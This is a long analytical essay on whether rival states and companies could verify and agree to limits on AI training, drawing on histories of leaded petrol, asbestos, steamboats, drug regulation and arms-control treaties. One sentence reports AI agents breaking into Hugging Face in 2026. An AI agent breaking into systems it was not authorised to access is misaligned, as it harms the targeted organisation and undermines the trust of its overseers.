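The announced terms contain no limit on AI development, so the channel has no compliance to verify. It does not check how many chips either country has, what models it is training, whether it has a secret project, or whether its government reports every incident. Calls through the channel could build some trust over time, especially if one side admitted to an embarrassing failure that the other had already detected. But if a government needs to be 80% confident that its rival has stopped training, calls will not be enough.

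### What would convince a sceptic

A useful trial would need two data centres, one American and one Chinese, each large enough for serious AI training. On randomly chosen days, the host would run a harmless job that broke the agreed rules, and visiting inspectors would try to identify those days. The trial would measure how often inspectors miss violations and how often they raise false alarms.

If the inspectors caught 11 violations out of 11, we could be fairly sure that they catch more than 75%, since a team with a lower rate would have at most a 4% chance of doing so well. To show in the same way that they catch more than 98%, they would have to catch 149 in a row. The host's security staff would also need to find out what the inspectors had learned about its models and methods, because a team that went home with the training code would have failed even if it had caught every violation.

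Rival companies could check each other's compliance on a smaller scale, without waiting for a treaty, by admitting the same evaluators to two laboratories and letting them publish the same measurements for both.

Undeclared sites call for a different test. Each government would give the other its register of chips, and the other would compare it with manufacturers' sales records and with the sites its intelligence agencies had already found. A register that included all of those sites would be strong evidence of honesty, because the government that wrote it could not have known which sites the other had found.

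## How long harmful technologies went uncontrolled, and what ended the delay

Governments have long experience with profitable technologies that hurt people. Comparing how long they took to act requires three dates for each technology: the first credible warning, the first binding control that lasted, and the end of most use. The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which followed a first volume in 2001.

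| Case | First credible warning | First lasting control | End of most use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 | About 1986 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | Early 1990s |
| Steamboat boilers, United States | 1817 | 1838 | 1852 |
| Untested medicines, United States | 1905 | 1906 | 1938 |

No government wanted to get rid of steamboats or medicines, so the last column gives the year of the law that made safety checks effective for these two. The whole process took 64 years for petrol, roughly 95 for asbestos, 35 for steamboats and 33 for medicines. In three of the four cases, a much earlier law had proved too weak.

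### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop its new engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data.

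In October 1924 five workers from a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more died at two other sites. New York banned leaded petrol. Sales stopped more widely on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May, according to the Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959).

The conference lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said nobody had shown any harm to the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and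 factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might be harmful, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research.

Most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory the companies funded. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He also found it in farmers from a remote Mexican village, and concluded that low levels of lead were natural and harmless. But if everyone has already absorbed lead, comparing more and less contaminated people hides much of the harm.

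The geochemist Clair Patterson came to the problem while working out the age of the Earth. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he began to wonder where it came from. Patterson and his colleagues used ancient ice from Greenland and other old material to estimate that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. He published his challenge to Kehoe in 1965. He also turned down research money from Ethyl, and soon lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

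Patterson's work made control possible, but a change in the car industry's interests probably brought it sooner. General Motors, which had sold Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would meet the new Clean Air Act by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a separate health rule, in case somebody invented a converter that lead did not damage. In November 1973 the agency announced limits on lead in all grades of petrol, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth of a cent per gallon (EPA 1973). Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but an appeal court restored the rule in 1976.

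Lead use in American petrol fell by 73% between 1975 and 1984. The EPA then cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, starting in January 1986 (EPA, 1985). Leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of sales by the time Congress's ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996 (EPA, 1996). The average American child's blood contained 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976 and 3.2 in 1991.

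Europe's move to lead-free petrol also depended on luck. The British government ruled it out in 1981 but accepted it in April 1983, within half an hour of an official report recommending it. A well-funded campaign and an approaching election help explain the haste. Germany supported Britain because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests. Nigel Haigh, who contributed this account to Needleman and Gee's chapter, thinks the European directive of 1985 might have failed or come later if either country's concern had been absent.

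The delay was longer in poorer countries. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope, the particles were jagged like glass. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, that nobody checked the man's story.

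The historian Peter Bartrip disagrees that officials were negligent. *Too little too late* argues that the medical evidence against asbestos was not compelling until the late 1920s, and that anyone who connects the early reports is relying on hindsight. On this view, the warning dates from about 1930, and the first control followed within a year. Bartrip has a good case against an early ban, but Deane's report was enough to justify an inexpensive survey of workers. When the government finally surveyed 363 of them, it found that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

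The British regulations of 1931 required dust control in parts of asbestos manufacturing. They did not cover the people who installed asbestos, often in worse dust. The authorities brought only two prosecutions before 1969. In 1955 Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa reported on 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two had been near asbestos, including some who had played on waste dumps as children.

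Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which made the hazard unusually hard to prove. A cancer diagnosed in 1955 might have come from dust inhaled in 1930. Factories had become cleaner since then, so their owners could say the danger was past, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Murray had accepted a version of this argument as early as 1906.

Asbestos imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980, then fell to 100,000 tonnes by 1993. Britain's full ban took effect in 1999. Most use had therefore ended before the ban, as happened with leaded petrol in the United States.

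The United States took longer to ban asbestos. The EPA issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of it in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that the rule was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, although it gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to switch. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan a month later. By then, American asbestos consumption had fallen to a tiny fraction of its 1970s peak, mainly because of lawsuits and substitutes.

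### Steamboat boilers

A burst boiler kills people at once and in public, so the danger of steamboats was easy to prove, unlike that of asbestos. After an explosion in 1817, officials in Philadelphia asked experts what to do and sent the experts' recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and five other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws covered only travel within each state. A boat going from Pittsburgh to New Orleans could largely escape them.

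Only Congress could close that gap, but many members doubted that the federal government should interfere with private property, and they expected owners to take care of such expensive boats. Engineers also disagreed about why boilers burst, so the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* calls this the first federally funded investigation of a technical problem. By 1838 explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans. That April the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and in July Congress passed a law.

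The law required steamboat inspections but lacked most of the provisions that would have made them useful. The U.S. Congress told inspectors to examine a boat "when called upon for that purpose" and did not define a safe boiler. Stein (1992) explains in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* that local federal judges appointed the inspectors and that the rules were loosely worded. Boat owners paid the inspection fee, so an inspector who failed too many boats could lose business to a more lenient one. The law also did not require engineers to have a licence.

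The act also required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence. Explosions still did not become rare, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits was not enough to make owners careful. This counts against David Sacks's hope that liability can replace regulation, although a modern company has more to fear from a lawsuit than a steamboat owner did.

In the eight months before the second law, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new act set up a federal inspection service under nine supervising inspectors and required pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers and pilots. The U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it met the requirements. Explosions continued, but they killed far fewer people over the next few years.

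### Medicines

In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed American patent medicines that contained undisclosed alcohol, opium and other drugs. A law passed the next year prohibited false labels and required makers to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, but it did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it.

In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped draft a much stronger bill. Makers of patent medicines fought it, as did some newspapers that relied on their advertising, and it was still before Congress in the autumn of 1937. A Tennessee company, Massengill, then began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and had checked the mixture for flavour but not for toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many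 of them children.

Selling a deadly medicine was not illegal in itself. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The 1938 law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the American application in 1960, thought the safety data were poor and repeatedly asked for more. In November 1961 a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it within days. The drug had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the applicant had given samples to doctors and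 some patients had got the drug abroad.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the US market. By October Congress had unanimously passed amendments that required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement was already in Kefauver's bill and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but caused birth defects. Congress dropped his main proposals on prices.

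### What caused the delays

Ignorance explains part of the delay in each case, but companies were responsible for some of that ignorance. Ethyl's money shaped what scientists knew about lead, and the directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, tried to stop Doll from publishing. *'Gift of God'*, by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, finds that officials and scientists in the 1920s were pressured to play down the danger of lead. This makes it hard to say how much of the delay was an impasse and how much was ignorance. The clearest impasses came after the facts were public, as with the drug bill between 1933 and 1938.

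Industry resistance was the main cause of the delay in controlling leaded petrol, and in controlling asbestos after 1930. This fits Olson's account, since the producers were few and their victims scattered. Companies could also resist without lobbying. Ethyl, for example, refused to let wholesalers handle its additive if they cut prices or sold alcohol blends.

A lack of substitutes explains much less of the delay. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised it as clean-burning. Four years later, he and his employer denied that any alternative to lead existed. Alcohol cost more, and General Motors could not have controlled it the way it controlled lead. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, Midgley calculated in 1923 that lead could bring in about $36 million a year. Asbestos also had a substitute in mineral wool, which some American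 oil refineries used in the 1940s. Both lead and asbestos looked cheap because their makers didn't pay for the damage.

Competition between companies mattered too. General Motors wanted a better engine because it was behind Ford, and steamboat captains raced each other for passengers and freight. The closest parallel to an AI company asking for regulation came after the Factory Act of 1833, when the head of the Wedgwood pottery asked the British government to extend the law to his industry because less scrupulous rivals could undercut a careful employer. Other potters objected, and the controls came about 30 years later.

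Few of these cases involved a race between states. Emery Hayhurst, one of the experts who defended leaded petrol in 1925, privately agreed that lead was dangerous but feared that strict rules would hold the country back "if we are to survive among the nations". But no government expected to lose a war by using alcohol blends instead of lead. Canada challenged the French asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization to protect its exports, and lost. These histories are good evidence about domestic politics but much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China can restrain each other.

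### When disasters lead to laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), added that the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time. An industry therefore loses its usual advantage of knowing about a problem first and deciding how to describe it. John Kingdon had argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a disaster only opens a window for new policy, and that passing a law before attention moves on also requires a ready proposal and enough political support.

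The cases fit Kingdon's account fairly well:

| Event | Harm | Was a proposal ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol poisonings, 1924 | At least 11 workers died | No | Sales paused, but no lasting federal law |
| *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | About 150 deaths | Yes | A federal law in under three months |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 deaths | Yes, since 1933 | A federal law in about eight months |
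| Thalidomide in the United States, 1962 | 17 affected babies | Yes | A federal law in under three months |
| Thalidomide in West Germany, 1961 | Thousands of affected babies | No | A full approval law only in 1976 |
| British television film on asbestos, 1982 | One patient's story | Yes, since 1979 | Tighter rules, with licensing in 1984 |

The number of victims does not predict the response. West Germany had by far the worst thalidomide disaster in the table, yet it took 14 years longer than the United States to require proof that drugs were safe and effective. Its parliament had passed a new medicines law only months before the scandal, which may have made another law seem less urgent. The British film, *Alice, a Fight for Life*, followed a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. It revealed little that experts did not already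 know, but an official committee had recommended stricter rules three years earlier, so ministers had proposals ready to adopt.

The 1924 poisonings killed fewer people than sulfanilamide did, and all the dead were workers who made the additive. Companies could therefore argue that drivers faced a different and much smaller risk. Nobody could make a similar argument about sulfanilamide, because it had killed patients who took it as medicine.

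A ready proposal is not enough to end the delay. British factories had many boiler explosions, and a parliamentary committee began investigating them in 1870. *State and the steamboiler in nineteenth-century Britain* quotes a witness who found it hard to understand why factory boilers went "without any inspection whatever". General inspection did not become compulsory until 1901. AI bills were already before Congress when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but none of the serious ones had become law by early December.

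Six events are also too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to find a waiting proposal once we know that a law passed. A better test would start with every disaster of a certain size, including forgotten ones. Birkland came closer to such a test by comparing types of disaster. He found that earthquakes changed federal policy more than hurricanes did, because an organised community of earthquake experts pressed for change.

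### What lists of late regulation leave out

The European Environment Agency chose most of its cases because somebody had given a warning and the authorities had not acted, so its list can show how delay happens but not how often. It leaves out harms that governments stopped early, which rarely become famous. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States is an exception, and we remember it only because other countries sold the drug.

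An invented example shows how such a list can mislead. Suppose there are 100 harmful technologies, and governments control 60 of them after 5 years, 30 after 50 years, and the other 10 never. The average delay among the 90 they control is 20 years. But a book about late regulation would cover only the 30, so its readers would think that control always takes 50 years and always comes in the end.

The agency also looked for cases where the alarm had been needless. A chapter of the 2013 report examined 88 alleged false alarms, in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless product or exaggerated a risk. It found that only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, which caused some deaths. Most of the others were real risks, unresolved questions or alarms that had not led to regulation. This is evidence against the view that precaution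 is usually needless, but it doesn't give the share of all warnings that prove false. Later research has also weakened some of the report's own warnings. The report devoted a chapter to mobile phones and brain tumours, but a large 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between them.

Even with these limits, the histories are evidence against the claim that a society can never control a profitable technology once an industry depends on it. All four industries were powerful or economically important, yet all eventually came under binding rules. Every country has stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. Control of asbestos is less complete, because Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine the material and India still imports large amounts, more than a century after Deane's report.

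These delays did great harm. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million living Americans were exposed to high levels of lead as young children. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, by which time scientists widely accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

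## When rival states and scientists did accept limits

A government could deal with leaded petrol or asbestos by regulating its own companies, but rival states have to agree to hold back together. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls such restraint "the exception, rather than the rule" when nations compete over weapons. To see what made the exceptions possible, we can compare the attempts on five questions: how many parties mattered, what the technology was worth to them, whether they had a substitute, whether they could check on each other, and what a country lost by staying out of the agreement.

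### Battleships

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 new warships, enough for the American fleet to overtake the British, according to a U.S. Navy history. Voters were tired of foreign commitments. The next president, Warren Harding, saw that arms limitation was popular, and in 1921 his secretary of state invited the naval powers to Washington.

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, limited the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the amount to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons.

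Japan had good reason to accept third place. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that it began the talks with 55% as many capital ships as the United States but only 18% of the American GDP. If the two countries had spent the same share of GDP on a race, Japan would have had about 18% of American strength, whereas the treaty gave it 60%. The United States kept its lead without paying for ships that Congress might not have funded anyway. Cheating was also difficult because spies could count the ships.

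The limits on battleships lasted 14 years, but some of the competition shifted to cruisers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't limit the number, so navies built many cruisers of almost exactly that size. In 1930 the powers put off most new battleships until 1937, and the three largest navies agreed to limit their cruisers too.

By 1934 Japan's leaders wanted a navy equal to the American one, and they gave the required two years' notice that they were leaving the treaty. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, treats this as a warning, arguing that the countries that stayed had spent years organising their navies around limits that their adversary no longer recognised. That is only partly right. The notice period kept the Americans from starting late, because Japan's notice ended the treaty for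 everyone at the end of 1936 and the Americans began their next battleship in October 1937, a week before Japan began the *Yamato*. However, the *Yamato* was nearly twice as large, because the Americans were still following the size limit in a later treaty that Japan had refused to sign.

### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. Its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

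The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe two changes that mattered to Moscow. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months, and that each country punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet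 Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and give them leverage. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have produced an agreement, although one might have been possible if the two countries had been equally strong. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

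By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals, and fallout from their tests was alarming the public. They came close to banning all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a scientific calculation, and opponents of a ban could always describe some way to hide an explosion, such as setting it off in a huge cavern.

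The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the need for on-site inspections by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the treaty, but after 1963 they carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before then. The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but did very little to slow the arms race.

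### Germs

Biological weapons were easier to give up, at least for the United States, because they are unreliable and it already had nuclear weapons. It renounced them on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for all its members, now 189 countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that none has ever used the convention's withdrawal clause.

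The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had no need to withdraw, because nobody was checking compliance. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders couldn't disprove this until after Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

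Inspections would have been difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. Daley adds that commercial secrecy and disputes over export controls also hindered the negotiations over inspections that failed in 2001. The ban has still made biological weapons disreputable, and no government openly claims to have them. A treaty without verification can therefore set a standard, but the standard does little to restrain a government that wants the weapon and expects to keep it secret.

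Biologists had more success in limiting their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Most experiments could go ahead in suitably secure laboratories, though some required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside. The most dangerous experiments remained forbidden. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the fears came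 to seem exaggerated.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the people who observed it gave up little. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and no big biotechnology company existed yet. A scientist who ignored the moratorium would also have had trouble publishing the results. Neither the moratorium nor these pressures restrained the Soviet weapons programme, which was taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

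### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. When two chemists identified the danger in 1974, the United States accounted for nearly half of world use. Consumers soon cut demand for spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays. European governments resisted similar rules for years. Britain exported a lot of CFCs, and its officials listened closely to the producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

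Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States pressed for a treaty mainly because it expected to gain from one. The article compares this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, using estimates from the time:

| | Benefit to the United States if it acted alone | Benefit if all parties complied | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
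| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | About zero | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, cutting CFCs would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country had cut them, so the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. It still needed the treaty in the long run because other countries' emissions were growing. Officials expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the treaty.

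The estimates rest on debatable assumptions, such as how to value a skin cancer death in 2165. But the controls really were low-cost, because companies were finding substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had dismissed the science in the 1970s but endorsed international limits in 1986. It had begun looking for substitutes under pressure from the American rules, and a global treaty would give it a worldwide market for them. So the first controls helped produce the substitutes that made stricter controls possible.

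Other governments had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a fund that started at $400 million, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. By the mid-2000s, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again after 2012, monitoring stations detected the rise and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions of that CFC then fell.

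Kyoto was a much worse bargain for the United States. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any deal that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries, and Kyoto set no limits for China or India. Some of its limits were undemanding. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions when it was already 30% below that level, and it could sell the difference. One influential estimate was that the agreement would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

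Those numbers are more open to dispute than the ozone figures, and Sunstein cites other estimates that put the cost of climate change far higher. Sunstein's forecast that most European Union members would miss their targets was too pessimistic, since the 15 older members together beat their joint target. But the United States never ratified, Canada withdrew in 2011, and the world's emissions kept rising. If American officials believed anything like the figures in the table, better enforcement would not have persuaded them to join, because they would have expected the United States to lose even if every country complied.

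### Technologies that people left alone

Sometimes people hold back without a treaty. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what was at stake:

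- Several countries rejected or restricted nuclear power, at a cost of $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines sooner, which might have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.
- No country has sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

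These sums are mostly benefits to the world, so they overstate how much the people making the decision stood to gain. A vaccine company would have earned only a small part of the value of ending the pandemic early. The ethics boards that review trials had even less reason to take a chance, since they get the blame when a volunteer dies and little credit when a vaccine arrives sooner. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which nobody pays the power company for. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* accepts that this is the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

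Deliberately cooling the planet is the best of the three cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more, so such a country could gain even if it paid the full cost. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has blocked the experiments that would show whether the method is safe. However, the estimate of direct costs leaves out the risk that a government that went ahead would be blamed for later droughts. Scientists' taboo on the subject was also fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

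None of these technologies lets one country defeat another. If India cooled the planet, Pakistan would be cooler too, and Italy could give up nuclear power and buy electricity from France. The cases are therefore evidence that social disapproval can outweigh large but scattered gains, but they provide little evidence about how a country would act if it feared falling behind. AI Impacts itself expects developers to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or a cooler climate. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post that treats such cases as grounds for optimism, objected similarly that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, whereas a reactor takes far longer to pay off.

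### What the successes had in common

| Case | Main parties | Value of what they gave up | Substitute | Could others check? | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Five navies | High | Cruisers, aircraft | Yes | A costly race | Held for 14 years |
| Nuclear control, 1946 | Two powers | Very high | None | Only with intrusive inspections | Little | Never adopted |
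| Test ban, 1963 | Two powers, plus Britain | Moderate | Underground tests | Yes, from abroad | Little | Kept, but testing continued |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Two powers, then many states | Low for Washington | Nuclear weapons | No | Little | Secretly broken |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few laboratories | Low at the time | Safer experiments | Partly | Lost standing and perhaps grants | Kept, then relaxed |
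| CFCs, 1987 | A few producers, then nearly all states | Low | New chemicals | Yes | Trade restrictions | Near-total phase-out |
| Greenhouse gases, 1997 | Dozens of states | High | Few cheap ones | Mostly | Little | Largest emitters not bound |

The four successes all had an acceptable substitute and some way to check compliance. The convention on biological weapons had no way to check compliance, Kyoto had too few substitutes, and Baruch's plan had neither a substitute nor inspections that both sides could accept. The number of parties does not explain the results, since two powers failed to agree on Baruch's plan in 1946, while almost every country gave up CFCs. Penalties for outsiders helped with CFCs, but the test ban worked without any.

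This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and there are only seven cases here, judged by people who already know how each one ended. Changing a single judgement could break the pattern. For example, if nuclear power was a good enough substitute for coal in 1997, the pattern would not explain why Kyoto failed. Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating the failure of 1946 as more than one observation.

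A larger sample suggests that political trust, a condition missing from the table, matters as well as verification technology. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Countries made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Satellites and sensors had improved in the meantime, but relations between the great powers had worsened. The sample includes only signed agreements, so it can't show how often talks fail.

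The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem that rivals can escape a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone, the biologists weren't risking defeat in a war, and both nuclear powers could keep testing underground. The battleship treaty comes closest to what an AI agreement would require, because five rivals limited the most important naval weapon of the day. Even in that case, the weaker side expected to lose the race, and the stronger side's voters did not want to pay for it.

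### The same conditions in AI

Limits on AI are easier to agree on while only a few developers and states lead the field. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one actor's defection tempts the rest. For now, a limit on the most advanced training would mainly need the consent of two governments.

The value of AI is the biggest obstacle. Additional nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable ceiling on AI's value. Dasdan adds that AI has both military and economic value, so a treaty that ended the military competition would still leave companies racing for profit. People who favour limits reply that AI is also exceptionally dangerous. Finke thinks countries accepted nuclear inspectors because they strongly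 believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and expects governments willing to negotiate over AI to feel much the same. But the leaders of 1946 failed to reach an agreement even though they had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

A country that stopped building more powerful general systems could still use today's models or build narrow ones to design medicines. The test ban similarly let weapons programmes continue in another form. But anyone who wants superintelligence for its military power will not regard a medical model as a substitute. A substitute can also undermine the limit it makes acceptable. Developers with limited computing power would work harder on algorithms, just as navies built cruisers when their battleships were limited.

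On verification, the two camps focus on different parts of the technology. The R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that outsiders can't tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, similarly argues that arms control was made for weapons that inspectors can count, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors can count chips, and that rivals have accepted intrusive checks before, including hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms. Both camps are partly right, because large data centres are hard to hide but research on algorithms is easy to hide. Even a right to inspect may go unused. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025),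 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has carried out the surprise inspections it allows.

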